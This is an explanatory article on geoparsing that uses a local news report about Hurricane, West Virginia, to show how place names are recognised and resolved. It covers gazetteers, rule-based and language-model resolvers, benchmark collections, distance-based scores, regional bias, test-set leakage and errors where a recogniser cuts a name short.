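# How language models misplace events: resolving ambiguous place names in text

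## How a name in a text becomes a point on a map

Geoparsing is the task of finding the place names in a text, which research papers usually call toponyms, and linking each one to a location on Earth. Disaster-response teams use it to learn from messages and news who needs help and where, and health researchers use it to follow outbreaks. Early systems relied on hand-written rules, while recent ones do part of the work with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. Because many places share a name, any of these systems can pick the wrong one and put an event in the wrong town, state or country.

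A short local news report shows how this happens. Hu, Kersten and Klan (2025) print it in *Scalable Toponym Resolution with LLMs* as a sample of their model's training text. According to a Putnam County dispatcher, sheriff's deputies and Hurricane police found two missing teenagers unhurt after a tip that they were hiding under a railroad bridge in Hurricane. The report doesn't mention the state. It comes from a collection of articles from 78 local newspapers, which have little reason to specify the state because their readers already know it.

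A reader from elsewhere might take "Hurricane" for a storm, and more than one town has the name. City Population's *Hurricane*, which reprints Census Bureau figures, gives Hurricane, Utah, 20,036 people in 2020. The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Hurricane* (2024) gives the West Virginia town 6,977. Kentucky also has a Hurricane. Nine states have a Putnam County, among them Florida, Ohio and New York, so the county name alone doesn't identify the town either. The two names together do, because Hurricane, West Virginia, is in Putnam County, while the Utah town is in Washington County and the Kentucky one is in Perry County. Nothing in the report explicitly places the town in Putnam County, but a reader infers it because a county dispatcher normally speaks about events in that county.

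A system that chose the larger town named Hurricane would pick the one in Utah, at 37.15° north and 113.37° west. If the text means Hurricane, West Virginia, at 38.43° north and 82.02° west, that answer is wrong by about 2,745 km. Researchers often score systems by accuracy within 161 km (100 miles), the share of names placed no farther than that from the correct point. The error here is about 17 times that limit.

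### The steps and their names

*Enhancing spatial and textual analysis with EUPEG* (Wang and Hu, 2019) divides geoparsing into two steps, as most of the literature does. The first, recognition, marks which words in a text are place names. In the report about the teenagers, it should mark "Hurricane" twice and "Putnam County" once. The second, resolution, links each marked name to a particular place.

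To do that, the system needs a gazetteer, which is a database of places. *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) lists the usual contents as names, place types and coordinates. Many gazetteers also record a place's containing units, meaning its country, state or province, and county or district. GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, two of the largest, are open and include contributions from volunteers. Looking up "Hurricane" in GeoNames returns several entries, and each is a candidate, a place that the name might refer to. Disambiguation is the part of resolution that chooses among the candidates.

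A system can give its answer as the number of a gazetteer entry, a pair of coordinates, or a full reference. A full reference names the place and enough of the areas containing it to single it out, as in "Hurricane, Putnam County, West Virginia, United States". Coordinates alone don't show whether the system chose the town, the county, or the state, because a point in the middle of Hurricane is also in Putnam County and West Virginia.

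A full place reference is still text, and a geocoder turns it into a point on a map. *Historical collaborative geocoding* (2017) describes a geocoder as having three parts: the written input, a reference dataset that pairs names with geographic features, and an algorithm that matches the input to the dataset. The paper's examples include Google's service and Nominatim, which searches OpenStreetMap. The input may be a complete street address or just the name of a landmark. If it is only "Hurricane", the geocoder, like any other system, has to choose among the places with that name.

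### How many places share a name

Leidner (2006), in *Toponym Resolution*, counted 42 places called London and more than 1,500 called Santa Ana. *Exploiting multilingual nomenclatures and language-independent text features as an interlingua* reports 14 places called Paris and 190 called Victoria. Such figures depend heavily on the gazetteer and on what counts as a separate place. Gritta, Pilehvar and colleagues (2017), in *What's missing in geographical parsing?*, treated places with the same name as distinct only if they were at least 1,000 km apart. By that rule, GeoNames held 26 Santa Marias, 25 Santa Cruzes and only 23 Victorias. Their count is the better guide to how often a wrong choice will be a serious error, but it is little help with neighbouring villages that share a name, which ambulance dispatchers need to tell apart.

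Leidner's test on ordinary news suggests that ambiguous place names are common, not limited to a few famous namesakes. He took 946 Reuters articles containing 6,980 mentions of places and looked the names up in a gazetteer of about 7.1 million entries. Only 12% of the mentions had exactly one entry. A program that chose among the candidates at random was right 30% of the time.

People also find some of these names hard to resolve. Leidner had annotators mark the correct place for each name. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 for the Reuters articles but 0.78 for a second set of reports, about Central America. The annotators had trouble telling small villages apart, even with a search engine.

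A smaller gazetteer would reduce the number of candidates but omit more places. In *How can voting mechanisms improve the robustness and generalizability of toponym disambiguation?*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2022) put Wikipedia at about one million places, GeoNames at 12 million and OpenStreetMap at 23 million. A system limited to the places in Wikipedia has fewer namesakes to choose between, but it has no entry for many of the villages, roads and shops where reported events happen.

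### From rules to language models

Early systems used hand-written rules to choose among candidate places. Leidner collected sixteen such rules from the literature and found little agreement about which ones helped. The most widely used rule looks right after the name for a larger place that contains it, as in "London, UK". Another picks the most populous candidate. A third assumes that a name refers to the same place throughout a text.

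In 2003, Leidner and two colleagues added their own rule, which selects the combination of places that fits into the smallest area on the map. It selects Paris in France when the text also mentions Versailles and Gennevilliers, and Paris in Texas when the text also mentions Bonham and Windom. The rule should also place the teenagers' bridge correctly, because the centres of Hurricane and Putnam County in West Virginia are only about 13 km apart.

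The rules did much worse on large numbers of names than these examples suggest. Choosing the place with the largest population was right for about 65% of the names it decided, but the gazetteer lacked population figures for so many places that the rule decided only 20% of the names in the Reuters articles and 45% in the Central American ones. The complete system built around the smallest-area rule decided more names but was right for 37% and 40% of them respectively, which is not far above chance.

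Learned rankers came next. They look up candidates as before, but learn how to weigh each clue from annotated examples instead of relying on a programmer's judgement. Hu, Sun and colleagues describe a 2012 ranker that considered, among other things, each candidate's population, its distance from the newspaper's home area and its relation to the candidates for nearby names. But annotated text is scarce, and the rankers often did poorly on material unlike their training examples.

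Instead of ranking candidates, other researchers divided the Earth's surface into cells and trained a program to predict the cell from the words around the name. CamCoder, a 2018 system of this type, learned from 1.4 million examples from Wikipedia. Entity linkers match names of all kinds, including those of people, companies and towns, to entries in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, so they cannot place a village that has no entry.

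The order in which a system resolves place names can matter as much as how it ranks the candidates. *Improving Toponym Resolution with Better Candidate Generation, Transformer-based Reranking, and Two-Stage Resolution* (Zhang and Bethard, 2023) describes a system that resolves countries, states and counties first, then uses the results as context for the remaining names. This works well when the larger place is less ambiguous than the smaller one. The teenagers' report is harder because there are nine Putnam Counties, so the town has to help identify the county as well as the county helping to identify the town.

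Language models changed what these systems output. In earlier work with a fourth author, Hu, Kersten and Klan fine-tuned several openly available models, training them further on examples of the task, so that they would write out the full reference for a marked name. The researchers then looked up that reference in GeoNames or Nominatim. In 2025 Hu and colleagues compared those models with older systems on seven public collections containing 83,365 place names.

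| Method | How it chooses | Accuracy within 161 km |
|---|---|---|
| CLAVIN | hand-written rules | 40% |
| CHF | hand-written rules | 52% |
| CamCoder | predicts a cell on the map | 59% |
| BLINK | entity linker | 74% |
| GENRE | entity linker | 78% |
| Vote among seven systems | the place that most of them agree on | 84% |
| Fine-tuned language models | write a full reference, then look it up | 90–93% |

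The comparison used the same names and the same measure for every method, so the gap between the rules and the language models is probably real. The exact percentages are less reliable as predictions for new text. One of the seven collections consists of Wikipedia articles, which are standard training material for language models, so the models' training data may have included some of those passages.

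Gazetteers are still useful. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) tested five text encoders, which are language models that turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages can be compared by similarity. When one encoder searched place descriptions for Australia, it ranked Nelson in New Zealand above every major Australian city and put Austria in its top ten. Matching by similarity alone often produced very large geographic errors. When the researchers made the search follow the gazetteer's hierarchy, which lists each place within a larger unit, it found the right broad region more often but improved little at the level of towns. The encoders are much smaller than the models behind current chatbots, so the errors those models make may differ in size.

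### Where errors enter

Each step can fail in its own way, and a later step can seldom correct an earlier error. If recognition mistakes the town name "Hurricane" for a storm, the system never looks the town up in the gazetteer and can at best place the event somewhere in one of nine Putnam Counties. Recognition can also cut a name short, such as "New London" to "London", and the lookup then returns a list of the wrong places.

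Ordinary words cause the opposite problem when a system mistakes them for places. *Geocoding multilingual texts* lists cities called And in Iran, To in Ghana and Be in India, and a system that matched every capitalised word against a large gazetteer would find them on every page of English. The paper's system therefore ignores a list of 5,489 place names, drawn partly from words that often appear in lower case. "Hurricane" is the sort of word such a list would include, and the system would then miss a real place with that name.

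Resolution can fail because the gazetteer has no entry for the right place or the lookup does not return it. Even when the right place is among the candidates, disambiguation can select another. Prominence bias is the tendency to pick the most populous or best-known place with a name when the text means another. It would place the report in Utah, and it could also misplace the county. In the candidate list that Hu, Kersten and Klan print beside the article, Putnam County, New York, comes first, so a system that took the first entry for each name would put the town in Utah and its dispatcher in New York.

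Errors can also occur after the model has identified the right place. A model may write "Hurricane, Putnam County, West Virginia, United States" and the geocoder may match it to some other entry, or to none. Even when every name is mapped correctly, the system still has to decide where the event happened. The report mentions Hurricane once for its police and once for the bridge. Both mentions lead to the same town here, but police often attend incidents outside their own town, and a system that used the first place name in the text would then put the event at the police station.

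A single score for the whole process mixes these failures together. Gritta and colleagues used such a score in 2017, running each system from raw text to coordinates because that is how people use them. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018), Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier also tested resolution by itself. They gave the system the correct database name for each place, so missed or shortened names could not affect the result and the remaining errors came from disambiguation. They had to leave out street names, buildings and festival venues, about 8% of the names in their collection, because GeoNames had no entry for them. The railroad bridge might well have been left out too.

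## Setting the test: sample texts, distance measures and what they hide

Researchers test a geoparsing system on texts in which people have already marked the place names and recorded the right location for each. A program then compares the system's answers with theirs. The score depends on which texts the researchers choose, which names they count, and how far off an answer can be and still count as correct. In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang and Hu (2020) ran CamCoder on eight public collections. It placed 84% of the names it recognised within 161 km of the recorded location on one collection and 29% on another.

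### The annotated collections

In 2022, Hu and colleagues found twelve public collections to test on, containing 98,300 marked place names in total. Six of these collections appear repeatedly in published results. The sizes below come from Wang and Hu, who put the collections on EUPEG, a website where researchers can run several systems on the same texts.

| Collection | Texts | Words per text | Marked names per text | Where the texts come from |
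|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGL | 588 | 315 | 8.0 | 78 local newspapers, 2009 |
| TR-News | 118 | 324 | 10.8 | local and international news, 2009–2017 |
| GeoWebNews | 200 | 404 | 12.6 | 200 news sites, one article each, 2018 |
| GeoVirus | 229 | 276 | 9.4 | WikiNews reports on epidemics, 2017 |
| GeoCorpora | 1,639 | 19 | 2.1 | tweets, 2014–2015 |
| WikToR | 5,000 | 213 | 6.3 | Wikipedia articles about places, 2016 |

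The Local-Global Lexicon (LGL) contains the report about the missing teenagers. Its makers picked newspapers from towns that share their names with other places, such as the *Paris News* in Texas and the *Paris Post-Intelligencer* in Tennessee. According to Horde-Vo and colleagues, 41% of its names belong to small populated places. TR-News mixes reports from the BBC and Reuters with articles about lesser-known namesakes, such as the Edmontons in England and Australia. GeoVirus is easier because most of its names refer to countries and major cities. GeoWebNews is a random sample of ordinary news and contains few names that are hard to resolve.

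The tweets in GeoCorpora are instead difficult because they are short, informal and full of abbreviations. Twitter's rules allowed GeoCorpora's creators to share only the tweets' identification numbers, so other researchers had to download the text again. By 2019, only 1,639 of the original 2,122 tweets were still available.

The datasets also differ in what they mark. GeoVirus covers only countries, cities and other administrative units, while GeoCorpora adds rivers, streets and buildings. LGL and GeoWebNews also mark words such as "Canadian", so a system that ignores such words loses points on LGL but not on GeoVirus.

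Historical texts need their own collections and often their own gazetteers. The War of the Rebellion collection contains American Civil War documents, mostly about the South, and another collection covers writing about the English Lake District. Gritta and colleagues note that modern gazetteers usually cover prominent name changes, such as Stalingrad to Volgograd, but miss obscure ones, such as Aegyssus to Tulcea in Romania. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) adds a newer historical test and points out that language models' good results come largely from short, contemporary texts.

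### Why WikToR is both hard and easy

Gritta and colleagues built WikToR with a program that started from about 10 million GeoNames entries, searched for names shared by places at least 1,000 km apart, and processed those names from most to least ambiguous. For each place, it downloaded the opening paragraphs of the Wikipedia article. The 5,000 articles cover 1,906 different names. Lima, for example, is a city in Peru in one article and a place in Ohio, Oklahoma or New York in others.

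A system that always picks the best-known Lima gets only one of these right. The best of the five systems that Gritta and colleagues tested in 2017 placed only 52% of names within 161 km of the correct location, and the worst placed 16%.

But a Wikipedia article about a place normally opens by stating where the place is. The article on Lima, Ohio, gives the county, state and country at the start, so a language model that writes full references can resolve the ambiguity by copying them. Local news often leaves those units out, as the report from Hurricane does. A high score on WikToR is therefore good evidence that a system uses containing units when the text supplies them, but weak evidence about how it handles the harder case where they are missing, which is more common in LGL.

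WikToR also can't be used to measure false alarms, because the program marked only the subject of each article. In an article about Victoria, it marked every "Victoria" and no other place. If a system finds a second town in the article, there is no label to check it against.

### Three scores and a worked example

Most scores for resolution start from an error distance, *d*, between the system's point and the point that the annotators recorded. For *N* names, the three that *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* recommends are:

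- accuracy within 161 km = (number of names with *d* ≤ 161 km) ÷ *N*
- mean error = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *N*
- area score = (ln *d*₁ + ln *d*₂ + … + ln *d*ₙ) ÷ (*N* × ln 20,039)

The last measure is usually called the area under the curve. Researchers sort the errors from smallest to largest, plot their natural logarithms, and calculate the share of the graph under the curve. With thousands of names, the result is almost the same as the average in the formula. The number 20,039 is half the Earth's circumference in kilometres, the largest possible error, so the score runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better. Because of the logarithm, the difference between 10 and 50 km affects the score much more than the difference between 1,000 and 1,040 km.

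Suppose a system places five names with errors of 1, 10, 50, 150 and 8,000 km. Four of the five are within 161 km, so the accuracy is 0.8. The errors add up to 8,211 km, which gives a mean of about 1,642 km. The natural logarithms of the errors are 0, 2.30, 3.91, 5.01 and 8.99, which add up to 20.21. Dividing that sum by 5 × 9.905 gives an area score of about 0.41.

Two other sets of errors show how much each score leaves out:

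| Errors (km) | Accuracy within 161 km | Mean error | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 50, 150, 8,000 | 0.8 | 1,642 km | 0.41 |
| 150, 150, 150, 150, 8,000 | 0.8 | 1,720 km | 0.59 |
| 1, 10, 50, 150, 200 | 0.8 | 82 km | 0.33 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows, although the second system never gets closer than 150 km and the third never makes a serious error. The mean separates the third system from the others but differs little between the first two, because the single error of 8,000 km dominates it. The area score separates all three, but few people can picture what 0.41 means. It corresponds to a typical error (the geometric mean) of about 57 km.

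The formula also fails when the error is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This often happens when a system uses the same gazetteer as the annotators, because it returns exactly the same point. Wang and Hu avoid the problem by adding 1 km to every error, which raises the score in the example from 0.41 to 0.42. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to compare scores from different papers to the second decimal.

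### What a 161 km circle forgives

A circle with a radius of 161 km covers about 81,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria. A system that places Hurricane, West Virginia, in the middle of Putnam County passes. So does one that places it in Charleston, the state capital, about 35 km from the town. Even the middle of West Virginia, about 125 km from the town, is close enough, so a system could work out only the state and still get full credit.

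That may be acceptable for a national map of news, but not for sending help. *DisasterTD* (2026), which locates disaster images using the place names visible in them, gives two examples of ambiguous names whose wrong candidates are between 9 and 18 km from the right one. Accuracy within 161 km would count any of those wrong candidates as correct.

Gritta and colleagues found no clear empirical reason for the 161 km limit in the earlier work that used it. Other researchers have used limits of 5, 16, 50 and 250 km. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* still prefers 161 km because gazetteers give different coordinates for the same place, and a generous limit keeps those differences from counting as errors.

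For large places, however, a tolerance of 161 km is too strict. Leppämäki, Toivonen and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical and linguistic perspectives on developing geoparsers with generic resources*, compared two gazetteers and found their points for Sweden more than 470 km apart. Both points are reasonable, but a system that returned one would fail a test based on the other. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with 29 common names, including China and Russia, so they left 3,147 records out of their scoring.

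Leppämäki and colleagues propose instead to count an answer as correct if the point falls inside the boundary of the right place. They tested this rule on a system for Finnish with 42 news articles and 980 tweets. On the tweets, accuracy within 161 km was about five points higher than accuracy by boundary. On the news articles, the distance rule was too strict, since its score rose by almost 20% once the system's points and the annotators' points came from the same gazetteer. A rectangle around each place worked nearly as well as the exact boundary, which helps because detailed boundaries are bulky and often unavailable. The two sets contain only about 700 place names, so the differences could easily change with other texts.

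Gritta and colleagues earlier proposed letting the permitted error grow with the size of the place, for example as the cube root of its area. That allows about 11 km for Greater London and 86 km for France. This fixes the problem for small places but not for large ones. Sweden would be allowed roughly 80 km, but its two valid points are nearly six times that distance apart.

### Identifiers, containing units and missing places

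Zhang and Bethard also score systems without using distance, by counting how often they return exactly the right GeoNames entry. This distinguishes the town of Hurricane from the county around it. It is the strictest test, and sometimes too strict, because GeoNames can list one city twice, as a settlement and as an administrative area, and a system gets no credit for picking the entry that isn't in the answer key. Systems built on other gazetteers can't be tested this way until someone has matched their entries to those in GeoNames.

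A middle course is to check each containing unit separately. If a system places the teenagers' report in Hurricane, Utah, it has the right country but the wrong state. If it answers "Putnam County, West Virginia", it has the right country, state and county but hasn't identified the town. Horde-Vo and colleagues similarly stop their gazetteer at roughly county level and accept the containing unit when the place itself is missing. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by matching a memorised name to an identical entry. For most users, a breakdown by country, state and county is probably more informative than any single distance, because it shows at which levels the answers are reliable.

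None of these measures means much unless you know how many names the researchers left out. In *Leave no Place Behind* (2023), a study of humanitarian documents, the annotator searched GeoNames for 561 names and found the right entry for 474. A perfect system could therefore link at most 84% of the names, but it would score 100% if the test ignored the rest. Gritta and colleagues left out the names in LGL that have no coordinates, about 16% of the total.

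Accuracy scores also often leave out names that a system fails to recognise. When Wang and Hu tested systems on GeoWebNews, the rule-based CLAVIN had the best accuracy within 161 km, at 94%. But it had recognised only 39% of the marked names, so it found and correctly placed at most 37% of them. The Edinburgh Geoparser, also rule-based, had an accuracy of 92% but recognised 54% of the names, so it found and correctly placed about 50%. A user who looked only at the published accuracy would have chosen CLAVIN, although it correctly placed fewer of the names.

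Scoring every system only on the names that all of them recognised makes the comparison fairer, but it changes the test. Gritta and colleagues tried this with five systems. On LGL, four of the five got better area scores, probably because names every system can find tend to be easy to place. On WikToR, four of the five got worse, because the easily recognised names there are often famous ones with many namesakes. It is safer to publish the share of all marked names that a system both found and placed correctly, alongside separate scores for each step.

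### Scores that vary from region to region

An average also depends on where the test places are. Gritta and colleagues counted 3,252 names in LGL that refer to places in the United States, followed by Russia with 166, the United Kingdom with 140 and Canada with 129. The United States accounts for 79% of the names in the ten most frequent countries. A system that was right for 95% of American names and 60% of all others would score about 88% on that mix. Leppämäki and colleagues also found that roughly half the names in four supposedly global English collections refer to places in the United States.

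In *Geoparsing* (2022), Liu, Janowicz and colleagues examined how performance varies by location. They tested recognition by running spaCy and NeuroTPR on the tweets in GeoCorpora, and resolution by running the Edinburgh Geoparser and CamCoder on LGL, GeoVirus and WikToR. They first had to correct some WikToR coordinates that had the wrong sign, an error that would move Hurricane, West Virginia, to the Taklamakan Desert in western China.

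Researchers calculated a score for each place rather than one for each collection. The score was either the share of the place's mentions that a tool recognised or the median distance error. They then compared the scores of each place's eight nearest neighbours with the average for all places. A cluster of unusually high values is called a hot spot, and a cluster of unusually low values a cold spot.

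For more than half the places, both recognition tools found at most a tenth of the mentions. Overall scores are higher, probably because the tools do well on frequently mentioned places. spaCy's hot spots were mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Malaysia. Its cold spots included Bahrain, Qatar, India and several South American countries, but also other parts of the United States and the United Kingdom, which a country-level score would miss.

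The resolution maps are harder to interpret. They contain only cold spots, which Liu and colleagues take as areas of poor performance, and CamCoder has more of them than the older, rule-based system. But the maps are based on distance error, and by the paper's formula a cold spot would be a cluster of *small* errors. Their reading holds only if they reversed the scale before drawing the maps.

Their results for shared names don't depend on the maps. For the ten most ambiguous names in WikToR, they measured how much the error varied among places with the same name. CamCoder's standard deviation was 2,771 km for Springfield and 2,743 km for Georgetown, so it must have placed some Springfields far better than others. The Edinburgh Geoparser produced no answers for five of the ten names. For Newport, its standard deviation was 5,705 km, compared with 145 km for CamCoder.

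Liu and colleagues also compared the collections with GeoNames. They divided each country into squares of 10 km and measured how differently each collection and GeoNames distribute places among the squares, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no overlap). The median country scored 0.96 for GeoCorpora and 0.92 for WikToR. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a few thousand places can't cover as many squares as the millions in GeoNames. Tests should still report results by region, with the number of names behind each figure. Both resolution systems are older than today's language models, so the sizes of these gaps may be different for newer systems.

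### From "solved?" to leaked test sets

In a 2019 competition on biomedical papers, the winning system scored over 90% on recognizing place names, which raised the question of whether geoparsing was solved. The test used only 45 articles from one field. Wang and Hu rebuilt the top three systems and ran them on the eight collections in EUPEG. The winner's F-score (1 is perfect), which penalizes both missed names and false alarms, was 0.92 on GeoVirus, 0.76 on GeoCorpora and 0.68 on LGL. On a collection of short, lower-case web sentences, it found about 10% of the marked names, and two other systems found none, because they relied on capital letters.

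Wang and Hu concluded that systems resolved place names well in well-edited news about prominent places, but not in short, informal texts with ambiguous names. Liu and colleagues rejected even the first part of that conclusion, arguing that the averages hid regional failures. Newer systems have since surpassed the ones they judged, and fine-tuned language models have placed more than 90% of names within 161 km of the correct location on a mix of these collections. The objections about text type and geography apply to the newer scores too.

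The collections have changed little. In October 2026 Horde-Vo and colleagues were still testing on LGL, GeoVirus, TR-News and WikToR, the newest of which dates from 2017. Newer tests mostly measure other abilities. *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) combines twelve datasets for eight kinds of geographic task, but it is designed to assess a model's existing knowledge of geography, which is only part of what is needed to interpret a particular news report.

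A language model may also have seen the texts in old public collections, or even the answers, during training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits that found such leaks in many general tests. For Llama 2, they affected more than 16% of one widely used exam set. People copy new test sets to other sites soon after publication, which makes them hard to filter out of later training data.

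There is good reason to suspect that language models saw the geoparsing collections in training, but no one has measured this directly. WikToR is the most likely to have been seen, because its texts are Wikipedia articles. CamCoder's developers could leave those articles out when they trained it on Wikipedia, but someone testing a commercial language model can't. LGL's articles have been online since 2009, and its answer file is public too.

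A leak also matters less for some answers than for others. Learning from many sources that Hurricane, West Virginia, is in Putnam County gives a model useful knowledge, but a model that has memorised the answer for one article may fail on the next one about the same town.

Researchers could check whether the test texts were in a model's training data. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025), a study of grammatical analysis, looked at the 20% of words in each test sentence to which a Llama model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those words are fairly predictable, the model was probably trained on the sentence. The study compared its test sentences with Wikipedia sentences, which were very likely in the training data, and found the test sentences much less predictable. The same check would work on LGL or TR-News for any model whose word probabilities are available.

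A more direct remedy is to annotate reports published after the model's training ended, taken from the kind of source the model will process. The sample has to be reasonably large, because with 200 names and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone can shift the score by about four points in either direction, and by more if many of the names come from the same few articles.

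## Recognising the whole name, and whether it refers to a place

A system can only look up the words it has marked, so during recognition it must decide which words belong to each possible place name and whether the writer is using that name to refer to a place. If it leaves out part of the name, it searches the gazetteer for a truncated one. It can also assign a location to a person, a language or an embassy by misjudging what the name refers to.

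A system that shortens "Kansas City" to "Kansas" can misplace an event by hundreds of kilometres. GeoNames lists Kansas City, Missouri, at 39.10° north and 94.58° west, and the central point of the state of Kansas at 38.50° north and 98.50° west. The two points are about 346 km apart, more than twice the 161 km limit, and the state is also wrong. If the text refers to the smaller Kansas City just across the state line in Kansas, the shortened name gives the right country and state, but the point is still about 342 km away.

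This error is much harder to catch than a garbled name that returns no result, because "Kansas" is a real place and the look-up succeeds. A reviewer who sees only a list of names and points has no reason to question it.

The effect of shortening a place name depends on which words are lost. Without "New", New London in Connecticut becomes London, about 5,400 km away. Shortening "Rosario in Santa Fe province" to "Rosario" keeps the right name but loses the province that distinguishes it from other Rosarios, though the rest of the document may supply it. Without "province", "Buenos Aires province" usually becomes the city.

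Words can go missing before the text reaches the system, while the recogniser is marking names, or during the look-up. The remedies differ, so it helps to find out where the words went missing.

### Text that arrives already shortened

Headline writers leave out the county, state or country a place is in, and newspapers abbreviate state names. Abbreviations are risky because the same letters can stand for several places. An American reader takes "Hurricane, Ky." to mean the town in Kentucky, but KY is also the international two-letter code for the Cayman Islands. The land records in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* contain "Chas. City Co", for Charles City County. A program that expanded this only to "Charles City" could place the grant in Iowa, which has a city of that name.

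Software can also cut names when it splits a long document. In *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025) divided reports into chunks because language models struggle to copy long texts exactly. Their program tried to split at double line breaks first, then at full stops, single line breaks, tabs, commas and finally spaces, until the chunks were the right length. A break at a comma can separate a town from its state, and a break at a full stop can separate "St." from "Paul". The researchers later rejoined neighbouring place names that had only a comma or a word such as "and" between them. That repairs "Rosario, Santa Fe", but it can't repair "New London" if the break falls after "New", because no recogniser would mark "New" as a place by itself.

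In the output, names cut in this way tend to sit at the edge of a chunk. Standard tests seldom reveal them, because the annotators usually read the same text as the system. If the state was cut from a headline before annotation, a system gets full marks for recognising the town alone. The surest check is to read the words on either side of the name in the original document.

Neighbouring chunks can overlap by more than the length of a long place name, so that every name appears whole in at least one of them. When two chunks return different versions of a name, the system should keep the longer one. The model should receive each headline together with its article, and the system needs a list of abbreviations that suits the country where the document was written.

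### Names that the recogniser cuts

Ryan Mioduski, who ran the Virginia land-grant test, describes a recogniser that reduced "St. Paul's Parish" to "St. Paul". GeoNames then returned the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km from the parish. Mioduski blames the modern gazetteer, but the shortened name probably contributed too. The missing word, "Parish", showed that the name didn't refer to a town. A search for the full name might have returned nothing, which would at least have alerted someone to the problem.

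Addresses are especially likely to be split up wrongly, because they combine several names. *Geo-knowledge-guided GPT models improve the extraction of location descriptions* (Hu, Mai and colleagues, 2023) examines tweets from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. One tweet asks for a rescue at "1280 Grant St. in Cypress, Texas 77249". Ordinary recognisers mark "Grant St.", "Cypress" and "Texas" as separate places, which could send rescuers to the middle of the street or the centre of the state. The paper therefore counts an answer as correct only if it matches the whole description.

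GPT-4 had an F-score of 0.394 on 978 tweets when the researchers asked, without giving examples, which parts of the text described locations. The score rose to 0.695 when they added 22 example tweets to the prompt, two for each of eleven types of description, such as street addresses, road junctions and motorway exits. Two other sets of 22 examples raised the score by at most another 0.023, so the choice of tweets mattered little. Presumably GPT-4 could already recognise an address, and the examples mainly showed it how much of the address to return. Newer models may need less help, but a few examples take little effort to add.

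In some of the remaining errors, GPT-4 returned a name that was too long. For instance, it gave "the intersection of I-45 & N. Main Street" where the annotators had marked only the two roads. When the researchers accepted any answer that overlapped the correct one by more than 75%, the number of missed descriptions fell by about 30%.

A recogniser can also keep only the generic part of a name. Madureira, Madruga de Brito and Niekler (2026), in *Geolocating News about Extreme Climate Events*, ran three recognisers on 983 German news articles. Only spaCy marked the German words for "city", "airport" and "town hall", on their own, as places. A gazetteer search for "airport" can return many unrelated places.

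When the recogniser cuts a name short, the missing words are still in the text, next to the part it marked. A program can check whether the next word is "City", "County" or "Parish", or whether "in" and another place name follow, and search for the longer name first, such as "Kansas City" before "Kansas". This simple rule would prevent many of the worst cases, but it needs the original text, not just a list of names.

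Some boundary errors still lead to the right location. In the Finnish tests of *Geographical and linguistic perspectives on developing geoparsers with generic resources*, about 20% of the names counted as false alarms still produced valid locations, in some cases because the recogniser had found the right place but marked too many or too few words. A recognition score can therefore understate how well a system locates places.

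### Names that the look-up cuts

Even when the whole name is marked in the text, the gazetteer search can match only part of it. Cafferata and colleagues describe an older, rule-based geocoder that placed "Dar-fur", an unusual spelling of the Sudanese region, in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, roughly 2,700 km away, probably because the hyphen led it to match only "Dar". The same geocoder placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao in the Philippines, about 11,000 km away. GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao, so the geocoder may have matched that word exactly and ignored "Mediterranean", which is more informative.

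These errors are easier to spot than the one with "Kansas", because the marked name differs from the name of the returned entry. A system should save both names, along with the alternative name that produced the match, because without it the "Davao" error looks inexplicable.

The search should try the whole name first, then spelling variants, including "Darfur" without the hyphen, and only then parts of the name. It should reject a match based on a common word such as "central". With strict matching, however, geocoders may find nothing for names that differ slightly from their entries.

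Systems sometimes have to trim a name before searching for it. Finnish adds endings to place names, so "from Helsinki" is "Helsingistä", while gazetteers usually list only "Helsinki". The Finnish system had to work out the basic form before each search, and wrong guesses were one of its main sources of error. Direction words can also cause errors. For "eastern South Sudan", a language model with a search tool chose the state of Eastern Equatoria, although the annotators had recorded the whole country. The older geocoder ignored "eastern" and chose South Sudan, as the annotators had.

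### What exact and partial scores say about boundaries

Cafferata and colleagues also tested how well systems recognise place names, using 467 English-language humanitarian documents with about 8,000 marked names. They scored each system on exact matches, which begin and end where the annotators' mark does, and on partial matches, which only have to overlap it. In the table, recall is the share of the annotators' names that a system found. "List" means the model returned only the names, in a data format called JSON. "Marked copy" means it repeated the whole text with symbols around each name, which the researchers call Markdown output.

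| System | Exact F-score | Partial F-score | Exact recall | Partial recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, marked copy | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, list | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, marked copy | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, list | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| spaCy transformer, untuned | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| spaCy transformer, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

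With a marked copy, GPT-5 found at least part of almost every name but got the boundaries right for only 83%. Roughly 16 names in 100 were too short, too long or divided differently. GPT-4o with a list had a better exact F-score and got the boundaries wrong for only about 4 names in 100, but it missed 14 in 100 completely. GPT-5's errors are preferable for most purposes, because a later step can extend a partial name but can't recover one the model missed.

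The spaCy results suggest that much of the gap comes from conventions about what to mark. Fine-tuning on the researchers' own annotations raised the exact score from 0.69 to 0.84 but the partial score only from 0.93 to 0.94. The untuned program was already finding nearly all of the places, so it mostly learned where these particular annotators marked the beginning and end of a name.

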